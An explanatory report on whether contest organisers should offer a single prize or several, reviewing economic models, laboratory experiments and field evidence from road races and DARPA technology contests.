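Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017), in *Effective Prize Structure for Simple Crowdsourcing Contests with Participation Costs*, reach the opposite conclusion from Ghosh and Kleinberg using almost the same model. Contestants again choose only whether to enter, and everyone has the same entry cost. But unlike in Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, they don't know how good their entry will turn out to be. Sarne and Lepioshkin give the example of people deciding whether to accept a nomination for an award, who can no longer change their past achievements and can't predict what an unknown committee will think of them.

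If the contestants are alike beforehand, each entrant is equally likely to take any place, so its expected winnings are the prize money paid out divided by the number of entrants, however that money is split. A single prize is paid out whenever anyone enters, but second and lower prizes go unclaimed when there are too few entrants. Sarne and Lepioshkin prove that no other division of the prize money attracts more entrants than winner-take-all.

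The table shows results calculated for this report from both models, with a pot of 100, an entry cost of 5 and a very large pool of potential contestants.

| Number of equal prizes | Average entrants if contestants know their quality | Average entrants if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| 18 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| 19 | 12.4 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

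The two results are compatible but differ greatly in size. Contestants who know their quality respond strongly to the number of prizes. Those who don't know it hardly respond until there are almost as many prizes as entrants, because with about 20 entrants, ten prizes almost never go unclaimed. An organiser who is unsure what contestants know would lose almost nothing by offering ten prizes instead of one, and might more than triple the number of entrants. This is riskier when the pot covers only a few entry costs, because prizes then go unclaimed more often.

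The advantage of winner-take-all in the right-hand column comes entirely from unclaimed prizes. If the organiser adjusted the prizes to the number of entrants and always paid out the full 100, every entrant would expect an equal share of 100 under any prize structure, so entry would be the same. *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests with costly entry* (Liu and Lu, 2019) allows prizes to depend on the number of entrants in this way, but its contestants know their own ability and choose their effort.

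Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, also find that winner-take-all attracts the most participants. They model a group of people who look for something an organiser wants, such as a security flaw in software. Each person knows what searching would cost them, and everyone who searches has the same chance of success. If several succeed, the organiser ranks them at random.

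Suppose ten people could search for a flaw, each would find it half the time, and the reward is 100. If the organiser divides the reward into ten prizes of 10, a searcher expects to win 5 whatever the others do, so only those with costs below 5 take part. With a single prize, a searcher expects to win about 10 even if all ten take part, because someone almost certainly finds the flaw and each searcher has an equal chance of winning the 100. Gersbach and colleagues prove that a single prize always attracts the most searchers, and that dividing the reward into equal prizes, one for each potential searcher, attracts the fewest.

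Their contestants have private information about their costs but not about their chance of winning. The most reluctant searcher to take part has the highest costs but is as likely as any other to come first, so a large first prize attracts it too. In Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, the most reluctant entrant is the one that expects to come last. Private information therefore favours flatter prizes only when it is about where contestants are likely to rank.

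But uncertainty about rank is not enough to make winner-take-all the best way to attract entrants. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) analyses equally able contestants who pay a fixed cost to enter and then choose how good an entry to produce. Prizes go to the best entries in order, and no contestant knows in advance where it will rank. In equilibrium, contestants choose their quality at random from a range in which every quality gives the same expected gain. The range includes the lowest possible quality, which guarantees last place among the entrants. Entering is therefore worth only what the last-placed entrant can expect, just as it is when contestants know their quality, so the middle column of the table applies here too.

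The explanation based on expected payouts holds only when contestants can neither foresee their rank nor improve it through effort. If they can improve it, a single large prize leads them to spend most of their potential gain on effort, while flatter prizes leave them more to cover the entry cost. This effect was milder in the first example because luck in a lottery contest already limits how much contestants spend. A flatter prize structure should bring more architects into the town's competition, both because they have some idea of their own strength and because they can improve their designs by working harder.

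Contestants can also know roughly how they compare without knowing how good any particular entry will be. In one of Sarne and Lepioshkin's examples, one strong contestant and four weak ones decide whether to compete for a pot of 1. The strong contestant's entry is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 2, and a weak contestant's any quality between 0 and 1. Entry costs the strong contestant 0.32 and each weak one 0.2. If the winner takes the whole pot, the strong contestant and one weak one enter. A second weak contestant joins once second prize reaches 13% of the pot, and a third at 45%. These are the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. There are also equilibria in which the weak contestants enter with some probability.

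If second prize rises above 61% of the pot, the strong contestant leaves because it is too likely to win first prize, which is now the smaller one. A much smaller second prize can also drive out the better contestant when that contestant has the higher entry cost. In another example, entry costs the better of two contestants 0.22 and the other 0.01. The better one needs to win a large prize often to cover its cost, so it drops out once second prize exceeds 28% of the pot. The other contestant would have entered anyway, so here the consolation prize reduces the number of entrants from two to one.

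## Does wider participation make up for lower effort?

An organiser who only wants a crowd can judge a prize structure by counting entrants. Most organisers also care about what the entrants do. A local authority that runs a gardening competition cares about total effort, because it wants the whole district to look better. A town with one library to build cares about the best single design. A second prize can raise total effort while lowering the quality of the best entry, or do the reverse.

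### Contestants who know only their own ability

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between first and second prize. He proposed a ratio of three to one, without saying what he wanted the prizes to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) answers the question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. It models the contest as an all-pay auction. Contestants know their own ability, meaning how burdensome they find each unit of effort, but only the distribution of their rivals' abilities.

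A larger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the strongest contestants, who are the most likely to win it. A larger second prize makes contestants of average or low ability try harder, because they have a better chance of coming second than first. But the strongest contestants try less hard, because they now lose less by coming second instead of first.

The table shows this for three practices competing for a pot of 1. The cost of a unit of effort is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1. The figures are original calculations from Moldovanu and Sela's formulas.

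| | Winner-take-all | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort at a unit cost of 0.5 (the ablest) | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Effort at a unit cost of 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Effort at a unit cost of 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Expected total effort | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Expected best single effort | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

A second prize of 20% lowers total effort by 6% and the expected best effort by 15%. Only the most able 37% of contestants cut their effort, but they supply nearly four-fifths of total effort under winner-take-all.

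Moldovanu and Sela prove that, for any distribution of abilities, a single prize produces the most total effort when costs are linear, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. Auction theory explains why. Under winner-take-all, total effort equals, on average, the most that the second-strongest contestant would spend to win the whole pot. With two equal prizes, it equals the most that the third-strongest would spend to win the whole pot, because the third-strongest is the first to miss out. The third-strongest never values the pot more than the second-strongest does, and unequal splits fall between the two cases.

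A single prize is also best when each extra unit of effort is easier than the last, because concentrating effort among the ablest contestants is then even more worthwhile. Baranski and Goel (2024) reach the same conclusion for contestants who fall into a limited number of ability levels.

*Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests (2011)* models a contest as an all-pay auction and similarly proves that no fixed division of the money beats winner-take-all for getting the best single entry. The programming site TopCoder gave two-thirds of the reward to the best submission and one-third to the second-best. In the three-practice example, that split would lower the expected best effort by a quarter.

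However, contestants here don't know their rivals' abilities and can enter for free, so practically everyone makes some effort even for a single prize, and a second prize would draw in almost nobody new. A contest that can gain or lose entrants is a fairer test.

### Rival contests

Azmat and Möller tested this with two contests that have equal budgets, where identical contestants with linear costs choose which to join. They allowed at most two prizes and assumed that effort influences the result moderately, a range that includes the lottery contest. The contest with the larger first prize always gets more total effort, even when the other attracts more participants.

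Suppose seven contestants choose between two lottery contests, each with a pot of 100. One contest pays everything to the winner and the other splits the money 70–30 between first and second place. An original calculation from Azmat and Möller's formulas gives an average of 3.8 participants in the contest with a second prize and 3.2 in the winner-take-all contest. The winner-take-all contest still gets more total effort, 62 compared with 56.

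In *From monopoly to competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2025) extend the result to any number of contests with pots of different sizes. If every organiser offers the prize structure that would get the most effort from a fixed group of contestants, none can gain by changing its own. With linear costs and identical contestants, that structure is winner-take-all.

They start from the fact that total effort equals the pot minus what the participants gain, as long as the organiser pays out the whole pot. When one organiser flattens its prizes, contestants leave other contests to join it. Those who stay face fewer rivals and gain more. Contestants keep moving until every contest offers the same expected gain, which is now higher than before. The flatter contest therefore has more participants, each expecting to gain more, so its total effort falls.

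Deng and colleagues give examples in which this does not hold because contestants differ in ability or the cost of effort is not linear. *The Allocation of Prizes in Crowdsourcing Contests* examines differences in ability. Contestants sort themselves by ability, as in Azmat and Möller's model, so organisers may do better with several prizes whether they want the most total effort or the highest individual effort.

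### Entry costs

Contestants may stay away because of rivalry or the expense of entering. Liu and Lu add an entry cost to Moldovanu and Sela's contest, so a second prize can attract contestants who would not otherwise enter.

In the three-practice example, suppose entry costs a quarter of the pot and a lone entrant receives all of it. Under winner-take-all, 1.5 practices enter on average. If the organiser splits the pot 80–20 whenever at least two enter, the average rises to 1.8, but total effort falls from 0.77 to 0.71 and the expected best effort falls from 0.56 to 0.48. The newcomers are the weakest entrants and make hardly any effort, while the most able practices reduce theirs. These figures are an original calculation.

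An organiser who wants effort may prefer to keep some contestants out. In the model in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry* (Fu and Lu, 2010), the organiser can pay contestants to enter or charge them a fee, and gets the most effort by attracting exactly two. The best design leaves contestants with no net gain, so the whole budget goes towards their effort and entry costs. Each additional entrant adds another entry cost, which leaves less of the budget for effort.

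In the earlier lottery contest with a pot of 100 and an entry cost of 5, the town could charge each practice a fee of 40 and add the fees to the prize. Two practices would enter, compete for a single prize of 180, spend 45 each on effort and break even. Total effort would be 90, compared with 75 from the four practices that enter when there is no fee.

### Steeply rising costs

So far, we have assumed that each extra unit of effort is equally hard. More often, each unit is harder than the last, which economists call a convex cost of effort. An architect can do the first week's drawing in normal working hours, but the tenth revision may mean working through the night.

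Convex costs can reverse Moldovanu and Sela's result. The strongest contestants already work so hard that adding more effort is very difficult, so a smaller first prize reduces their effort only slightly. Weaker contestants can still add effort easily. If costs rise with the square of effort in the three-practice example, Moldovanu and Sela find that the best split is about 63–37. The second prize helps even if the organiser can use an entry fee to keep out the weakest contestants. They also mention the economist Avinash Dixit, who offers $20 to the student who claps longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that he should award several prizes because the pain of clapping rises so steeply.

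In that example, by an original calculation, the 63–37 split raises total effort by only about 4% over winner-take-all and lowers the expected best effort by 12%, so the town with one library to build should still offer a single prize.

The case for sharing is stronger when contestants are equally able and know it. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) describes a result by Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) for all-pay auctions of this kind. When costs are convex, more unequal prizes reduce effort, so effort is lowest under winner-take-all and highest when everyone except the last-placed contestant gets an equal prize.

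Identical contestants compete until their expected gain is zero. With three of them and a pot of 1, each one's effort therefore costs a third of the pot on average, whatever the prize structure. A single large prize makes their efforts vary more, from almost nothing to very high. Because cost rises faster than effort, this wider variation means less effort on average for the same average cost. If cost equals the square of effort, total effort averages 1.50 with a single prize and 1.67 with two equal prizes, while the expected highest effort falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

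Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, find similar results for contests with many contestants, who may differ in ability. Many prizes of different values produce the most effort when costs are convex, or when costs are linear but contestants dislike risk.

Kim and colleagues then show that this argument for sharing fails if contestants can choose how much risk to take. In the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a railway company held a contest to find the best locomotive. One entrant relied on a horse, which was fairly predictable, while another tried an untested design that might have been extremely powerful or failed completely. Such contestants can get a chance of an outstanding result by choosing a bolder design instead of varying their effort, so they can work steadily and avoid the heavy burden of extreme effort.

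With convex costs and many other kinds, winner-take-all then produces at least as much expected effort as any other prize structure. In the example with squared costs, total effort is 1.22 with either one prize or two equal prizes. The expected best result is 0.73 with one prize and 0.55 with two, because a single prize encourages bolder designs. An organiser who dislikes unpredictable results might still prefer to split the money.

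### One contestant far ahead

Szymanski and Valletti argue for a second prize when one very strong contestant faces two others. Their argument depends on inequality between the contestants instead of rising costs. An original calculation with the nested lottery contest shows how it can work. Suppose a unit of effort costs 0.1 for the strongest practice and 1 for each of the other two.

| Arrangement | Effort of the strongest | Effort of each other practice | Total effort |
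|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 1.13 |

In a winner-take-all contest, each of the weaker practices has about a 5% chance of winning. The second prize roughly doubles their effort, which makes the strongest practice less certain of first place, so it works harder too. Here the second prize raises both total effort and the best single effort.

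The advantage has to be very large. If the strongest practice's costs are a fifth of the others', the 80–20 split leaves total effort almost unchanged. If its costs are half of theirs, the split cuts total effort by about an eighth. Azmat and Möller also point out that Szymanski and Valletti's results cover only contests with no more than four contestants.

Another way to keep weaker contestants interested is to leave more to luck. In 2000 the International Table Tennis Federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. Deng and colleagues quote an explanation that China's dominance had given other teams little incentive and that shorter games improved their chances. Stronger competition could also make the Chinese team work harder.

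### Heavy-tailed luck

The kind of luck also matters. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies identical contestants whose results equal their effort plus luck. In equilibrium they all make the same effort, so luck alone decides the ranking. A little extra effort helps a contestant only if it moves them past the next one, so the incentive to work depends on how close together the results are.

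Luck is heavy-tailed when extreme results are fairly common, as they are in book sales. Suppose each of five contestants has a 1/*x*² chance of a lucky draw above *x*, for any *x* above 1. The best result then beats the second-best by 2.03 on average, while the fourth beats the fifth by only 0.16. So a little more work often lifts a contestant from last place to fourth, but rarely from second to first.

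Prize money therefore raises effort more when it goes to lower ranks. If costs rise with the square of effort, four equal prizes get 64% more effort from each contestant than a single prize does. But if luck is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, the average gaps are all the same, and a single prize gets four times as much effort as four equal prizes. Both figures are this report's own calculations from Drugov and Ryvkin's formulas.

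The general test is the failure rate, which is the probability that a contestant's luck goes no further once it has reached a given level. If the rate rises with the level, winner-take-all gets the most effort. If it falls, the organiser should reward everyone except the last contestant equally. Since all contestants make the same effort, whatever raises total effort also raises the expected best result. But the number of contestants is fixed, so the extra effort comes from better incentives rather than wider participation.

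### A high minimum effort

*Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints* (Megidish and Sela, 2013) presents a model in which wider participation can make up for weaker incentives. Contestants know only their own ability and can take part only if their effort reaches a minimum standard. When the standard is fairly high, sharing the pot equally among all participants produces more total effort and a higher top individual effort than winner-take-all, even though nobody then has a reason to exceed the minimum.

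If the three practices in the earlier example, with unit costs between 0.5 and 1, faced a minimum effort of 1, meeting it would cost the strongest possible practice half the pot and the weakest possible one all of it. These figures are an original calculation.

| | Winner-take-all | Equal shares for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of participants | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| Chance that nobody takes part | 48% | 26% |
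| Expected total effort | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Expected best single effort | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The single prize produces better work when someone competes for it, but almost half the time nobody does. If the minimum were one-third instead of 1, the comparison would reverse. All three practices would take part for an equal share, but their total effort would be only 1.00, compared with 1.27 under winner-take-all.

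Unlike the entry cost discussed earlier, the minimum effort gives the organiser some benefit. A registration fee or a compulsory site survey uses up a new entrant's money without improving any design, but a practice that just meets a demanding standard produces a design that the town could build.

### The best entry when few may turn up

The risk of an empty contest also explains why *The Role of Participation in Innovation Contests* (Stouras, Hutchison-Krupat and Chao, 2022) favours several awards where *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* favours one. Both papers concern the best submission, but in the 2022 paper the firm knows only how many people could enter, not how many will or how able they are. If the firm makes the contest too easy, the crowd of entrants discourages effort, and if it makes the contest too demanding, it may get too few entries to be useful. Offering several awards gives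 the firm some protection against getting too few entries.

Extra entrants can improve the best entry even when they are weak, if nobody's effort changes. In Sarne and Lepioshkin's example with one strong contestant and several weak ones, a second prize of 13% brings in a second weak contestant. By this report's own calculation, this raises the expected quality of the best entry from 1.08 to 1.13. The gain is modest because the strong contestant usually produces the best entry. An organiser can rely on Ghosh and Kleinberg's one-third guarantee for winner-take-all without knowing anything about the contestants' abilities or costs.

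*From Monopoly to Competition (2021)*, an earlier version of the work by Deng and colleagues, describes a 2020 study by Stouras and co-authors in which rival organisers each want the best submission. These organisers offer several prizes if quality is sensitive to effort and one if it is not. This matches Azmat and Möller's finding that contestants avoid contests with steep prizes when effort largely decides the result. In *Dueling Contests and Platform's Coordinating Role*, Stouras, Erat and Lichtendahl (2025) find that in contests driven by luck, two competing organisers offer fewer and larger prizes than a single organiser would.

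The table compares winner-take-all with the flatter prize structures discussed above. "Fixed" means that the model sets the number of contestants in advance.

| Condition | Effect of flatter prizes on entry | Effect on total effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ability, linear or concave costs | Fixed | Falls | Moldovanu and Sela |
| Identical contestants choosing between lottery contests, linear costs | Rises | Falls | Azmat and Möller |
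| Private ability, entry cost of a quarter of the pot | Rises | Falls | Original calculation in Liu and Lu's setting |
| Convex costs | Fixed | Can rise | Moldovanu and Sela; Fang, Noe and Strack |
| Convex costs, contestants choose their own risk | Fixed | Does not rise | Kim and colleagues |
| One contestant far ahead of two others | Fixed | Can rise | Szymanski and Valletti |
| Luck with a falling failure rate | Fixed | Rises | Drugov and Ryvkin |
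| High minimum effort, equal shares for participants | Rises | Rises | Megidish and Sela |

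## What happened when prize structures were tested?

An ideal test of a second prize would offer some people a single prize and others a first and second prize worth the same in total, let anyone decline to compete, and record who enters. Each experiment below does only part of this. In one, people can stay out, but everyone who competes shares the prize, while the others offer ranked prizes but require everyone to compete.

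### A prize shared by achievement

In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) asked Purdue University students to add sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. Everyone first did this for a piece rate of $0.40 per correct answer, which showed how good each student was at the task.

In the main experiment, 69 students worked through six more rounds. In each, they could take the piece rate again or compete with three opponents for $20. In three rounds, the student with the most correct answers won the full $20. In the other three, the $20 was divided in proportion to correct answers, so a student who supplied a quarter of the group's correct answers received $5.

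Each student faced the recorded performances of three students from earlier sessions, which let the experimenters choose how strong the opposition was. Before deciding, each student saw the three opponents' piece-rate scores. A third of the groups contained a "superstar", one of the best performers from the earlier sessions.

| Opponents | Best opponent's score | Average score of the three | Entered when the winner took all | Entered when the prize was shared |
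|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a superstar | 22.0 | 11.5 | 7% | 51% |
| Stronger group, no superstar | 16.4 | 14.1 | 25% | 43% |
| Weaker group | 8.4 | 7.4 | 91% | 93% |
| All groups | 15.6 | 11.0 | 41% | 62% |

Sharing the prize had almost no effect on whether students who faced weaker opponents entered, since nearly all of them entered anyway. It had a large effect on students who had little chance of coming first. Entry was significantly higher with a shared prize among students who had scored below their group's average, while the difference among the other students was small enough to be chance.

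The payoffs explain the pattern. A student who gets *x* answers right, in a group that gets *T* right in total, earns $20 × *x*/*T* from the shared contest and $0.40 × *x* from the piece rate. The contest therefore pays better whenever the group gets fewer than 50 answers right, and a student's own ability matters only through its small effect on that total. Consistent with this, students' own scores did not predict whether they entered the shared contest, but their opponents' average score did. Entry into the winner-take-all contest was related to students' own scores and the best opponent's score.

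A proportional share differs from a second prize because every correct answer earns something, so nobody has to beat anyone to be paid, and there is no gap in reward between first and second place. For people who care only about their average winnings, a quarter of $20 is worth the same as a one-in-four chance of $20, so the change is equivalent to replacing an all-pay auction with a lottery contest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a dominant rival keeps weaker contestants out of a winner-take-all contest and that they return when the reward is less all-or-nothing, but it doesn't measure how many would return for a second prize.

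The scores allow a rough guess at whether a second prize would have helped. In the superstar groups, the best opponent averaged 22 and all three averaged 11.5, so the other two averaged only about 6. A typical student, who had scored 9.6, could expect to come second. But that student could earn $4 or $5 from the piece rate instead, so a second prize would have to be roughly a fifth to a quarter of the $20 to be worth competing for, even if second place were certain. In the stronger groups without a superstar, the two lesser opponents averaged about 13. The typical student would probably have come last there, so a second prize would have been little help.

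The shared contests produced 1,509 correct answers, 40% more than the 1,077 from the winner-take-all contests. The whole increase came from wider entry. The shared contests drew 129 entries instead of 85, and their average entrant got 11.7 answers right instead of 12.7 because more of the entrants were weak. Individual students did about equally well under both rules. In the earlier sessions, where students had to compete, they averaged 13.4 correct answers with a single prize and 13.6 with a shared one.

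So there was no sign of the drop in effort that the models predict when rewards are flatter. But five minutes of addition is a poor test of that prediction, because a student who has already sat down to do sums gains little by working slowly, whereas an architectural practice saves a lot of money by leaving out a scale model.

The 40% also counts only work done inside the contests. Students who declined to enter did the same sums for the piece rate, and including their answers gives nearly identical totals of 2,580 and 2,517. Sharing the prize moved work into the contest without creating much new work. This is useful to a sponsor who wants people to work on one problem instead of another, but an employer whose staff would be working anyway gains very little.

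Some entries were also mistakes. Cason and colleagues estimated what each student could have expected to earn, given the scores they had seen. By that estimate, the piece rate would have been the better choice in 36% of entries, whereas only 8.5% of refusals were wrong. Students chose correctly 86% of the time when the winner took all, but only 69% of the time when the prize was shared. One student who had scored 14 faced opponents who had scored 13, 15 and 21. In the next round, the student scored 20 and the opponents scored 20, 20 and 23. A proportional share would have paid the student $4.80, compared with $8 from the piece rate. Entry declined somewhat over the rounds, so figures from a single short session may overstate how many people would keep entering.

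### Ranked prizes and people who know they are behind

In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber (2010) used ranked prizes but required everyone to take part. They put 468 people into groups of six and paid them 20 cents for each paper maze they solved in 15 minutes. In a second 15-minute round, each group had $30 in prize money. In some groups, everyone received $5 regardless of performance. In others, the best solver received the whole $30. The rest had five prizes of $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1.

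Before the second round, Freeman and Gelber told half the groups how everyone had scored in the first. In those groups, people solved an average of 18.6 mazes for the five prizes, 16.1 for the single prize and 15.6 for equal pay. In the other groups, where people knew only their own scores, the averages were 16.4 for the five prizes, 16.5 for the single prize and 12.9 for equal pay.

The next table shows how many more mazes people solved in the second round than in the first, calculated from Freeman and Gelber's regression estimates. It separates people who had ranked in the upper half of their group from those in the lower half.

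| | Equal pay | Single prize | Five prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the scores, upper half | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Knew the scores, lower half | 2.4 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Did not know the scores, upper half | −0.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Did not know the scores, lower half | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

People who knew they were in the lower half improved no more for a single $30 prize than for a flat payment they would have received even if they did nothing. This is about as close to dropping out as the experiment allowed. They tried harder again when there were five prizes, and the upper half worked almost as hard as they did for the single prize. When people did not know where they stood, the weaker ones kept trying for the single prize, so there was no lost effort for the five prizes to restore.

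The result supports the models' assumption that what contestants know about each other affects how hard they try. In Baye and colleagues' model, the weakest contestant gives up because they know how strong the others are, while in Kirkegaard's the weakest contestant keeps trying because they don't know this. An organiser who publishes interim rankings has more reason to offer prizes for lower places than one who keeps the rankings secret.

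The difference between the five prizes and the single prize is less certain than it looks from the averages. For the groups that knew the scores, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 4% in one statistical test and 10% in a regression. The five prizes also spread the money much more evenly than adding a second prize typically would, since everyone except the last-placed person received something. Someone ranked fifth out of six might work hard for the $2 and $1 prizes but see a second prize as almost as far out of reach as the first.

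Freeman and Gelber also compared the best score in each group, and five prizes again did better than a single prize, though by a smaller margin. This is surprising because splitting the money lowers the expected best effort in most of the models with a fixed number of contestants. However, there were only 13 groups in each condition.

Freeman and Gelber's participants reported their own results, and some claimed mazes that they had not properly solved. The totals exclude these mazes. When people knew the scores, false claims averaged about half a maze per person with either the single prize or the five prizes, compared with a fifth of a maze under equal pay. Compared with equal pay, the single prize led to many more false claims in the upper half but no more in the lower half. Apparently, people who thought they could not win saw little point in either working or cheating.

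### Dropouts and workaholics

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, effort rises smoothly with ability and nearly everyone makes some. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested this kind of theory in the laboratory. Average behaviour was consistent with it, but individual participants with low ability made little or no effort, and those with high ability made more than the theory predicts.

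If weak contestants drop out more readily than in the model, there are more of them for a second prize to bring back. If strong contestants try too hard, the organiser may also lose less by shrinking the first prize than the calculations in the previous section imply. Both tendencies favour several prizes, but an organiser who looked only at the totals would miss them. *And the first runner-up is*, an experimental paper on contests with several winners, reports that Müller and Schotter, and Harbring and Irlenbusch (2003) in an earlier experiment, both found more effort in all-pay contests with several prizes than in those with one.

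### Spending more than the theory predicts

Second prizes look worse in lottery contests. In *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests*, Sheremeta (2009) put students in groups of four and gave each student 60 francs per round, in a laboratory currency worth two US cents a franc. They could keep the money or spend any part of it on a better chance of winning. The contest followed the nested lottery rules described earlier, and everyone was equally strong. Most of the 132 students played 30 rounds with one prize structure and then 30 with another. The prizes always totalled 120 francs.

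| Prizes | Predicted effort of each | Actual effort of each | Predicted gain of each | Actual gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 90 and 30 | 20.0 | 29.3 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| 60 and 60 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 12.5 | 8.4 |

Total effort fell as the prizes became more equal, as the theory predicts. But moving a quarter of the pot to second place reduced effort by only 2%, instead of the predicted 11%, and the difference from a single prize was statistically clear only in the last 15 rounds. Moving half the pot reduced effort by 28%, more than the predicted 22%, but this comparison is between different sessions, so differences between the students may explain part of the drop.

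A second prize of a quarter of the pot thus cost the organiser almost nothing, but it also gave contestants little. Their average gain rose from zero to 0.7 francs, when it was predicted to rise by 2.5. Everyone in this experiment had to compete, but people with a choice would have had hardly any more reason to enter for the 90–30 split than for the single prize, and much more reason to enter for two equal prizes. A modest second prize cannot cover much of an entry cost if contestants spend nearly as much as they did for a single prize.

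Sheremeta also found that more students spent nothing with a single prize than with the 90–30 split, and more spent the full 60. Everyone had the same chance of winning for the same spending, so weakness cannot explain why some dropped out. Students who had chosen more safe options in a separate set of gambles spent less on average, so some people probably avoid winner-take-all contests because they dislike risk. A second prize might bring back cautious contestants as well as weak ones.

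Part of the overspending came from the size of the students' allowance. In an extra session, 12 students received 40 francs per round instead of 60. They spent an average of 21.6 francs with a single prize, slightly below the predicted 22.5, and 21.0 with the 90–30 split. Sheremeta suggests that people make errors and that a larger allowance lets them overspend by more. Another essay in the same dissertation finds evidence that people also value winning for its own sake. If so, coming first is worth more than the prize money, and moving some of the money to second place weakens the incentive to win less than it would if people cared only about money.

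People also compete too often when competing costs money. In *Contests with entry fees*, participants entered more often than theory predicts when the fee was high, and they overspent at every fee level in groups of both two and three. Like the students who wrongly gave up a piece rate, they accepted contests that left them worse off on average. An organiser may therefore be able to fill a one-off contest with a smaller consolation prize than the models imply. Firms that enter contests every year may behave more as the models predict.

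### Prizes in road races

The main field evidence is about organisers. In Azmat and Möller's model, contests that compete for participants should give a larger share of their prize money to the winner when luck matters more. They tested this on 368 men's road races from 2004 and 2005, most of them in the United States, listed in a directory that elite runners use to plan their season. The races ranged from 5 kilometres to longer than a marathon.

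They used race distance as a measure of luck. Weather, nutrition and the course have longer to affect a marathon, and elite runners typically run only two a year, so their past results are a weaker guide to their current form. The best evidence comes from Ken Young, a statistician who tried to predict the winners of 274 races from past performance. His ratings picked the winner in 41% of races between 10 kilometres and the marathon, almost as often as in shorter races, so the drop to 20% mentioned earlier occurs only at the marathon.

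Prizes follow the same pattern. The winner receives about 63% of the combined first and second prize money in races up to 10 kilometres, and about 66% in marathons. (Azmat and Möller call this figure a ratio between the two prizes, but its size only makes sense as first prize's share of their total.) If the runner-up receives $1,000, the winner receives about $1,700 in a short race and $1,930 in a marathon. At intermediate distances the share is about 64%, which is not statistically different from the share in short races. The gap between first and third prize also widens at the marathon. First prize's share of all the prize money rises from 45% to 48%, but that increase could be due to chance.

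Marathons differ from 5-kilometre races in many other ways. In the data, they offered nearly eight times as much prize money on average, $23,207 compared with $2,990. Azmat and Möller adjusted for the amount of prize money, the weather, the number of participants, championship status, the type of course and the previous year's winning time, but the difference in prizes hardly changed.

The direction of the effect fits Azmat and Möller's theory, but its size is modest. In their model with at most two prizes, an organiser who wants to attract participants should either give everything to the winner or pay first and second place equally. Real organisers do neither, at any distance. Azmat and Möller acknowledge that other economists also predict steeper rewards in riskier contests, but on the grounds that people need a larger prize to keep working hard when luck weakens the link between effort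 and results. They argue that race organisers care more about attracting famous runners than about making them try harder. Even so, organisers might choose the same prizes for either reason, or because they copy other marathons.

The data cannot show whether flatter prizes brought in more runners, because the directory did not record how many elite runners took part. Azmat and Möller summarise two other studies of how runners respond to prizes. Maloney and McCormick (2000) found faster times in races with higher average prizes and larger differences between prizes. Lynch and Zax (2000) also found faster times in 135 races that offered more money, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for who was running. Better prizes had attracted faster runners without making anyone run faster. This agrees with the models in which able contestants choose the contests with the largest prizes, but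 it does not show whether a second prize attracts slower runners.

A field example from the American poultry industry is closer to the shared prize in the Purdue experiment. Poultry companies make the farmers who supply them compete to keep costs down, and in 1984 one company replaced payment by rank with payment in proportion to performance. Cason and colleagues cite an estimate by Zheng and Vukina (2007) that performance improved as a result. Because the farmers were already suppliers, the change is evidence about effort rather than entry.

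### DARPA's technology contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run several contests with different prize structures. Three were for driverless vehicles, and another, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), was for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software.

| Contest | Prizes | Teams at an early stage | Teams in the final |
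|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1 million to the winner | 106 applied | 15 |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2 million to the winner | 195 applied | 23 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 89 applied | 11 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $2 million to each of seven semi-finalists who advanced, then $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in the final | About 40 in the semi-final | 7 |

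Nobody won DARPA's 2004 desert race, in which the best vehicle covered just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a 132-mile desert race in 2005. Azmat and Möller mention the 2005 race as an example of a contest whose organiser wants effort and therefore gives everything to the winner. In 2007 DARPA kept first prize at $2 million and added prizes for second and third place.

Applications fell by more than half between 2005 and 2007, but the contest also became much harder and more expensive, so the drop doesn't show that a second prize drives teams away. The 2005 teams had to cross an empty desert, while the 2007 teams had to drive through a mock town, obey traffic rules and avoid other moving vehicles. Five teams had also completed the desert course by then, so a newcomer in 2007 knew that it would face proven rivals. The rise in applications between 2004 and 2005 is equally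 hard to interpret, because the prize grew but teams also had an extra year and a half to prepare and knew that nobody had come close to winning the first time.

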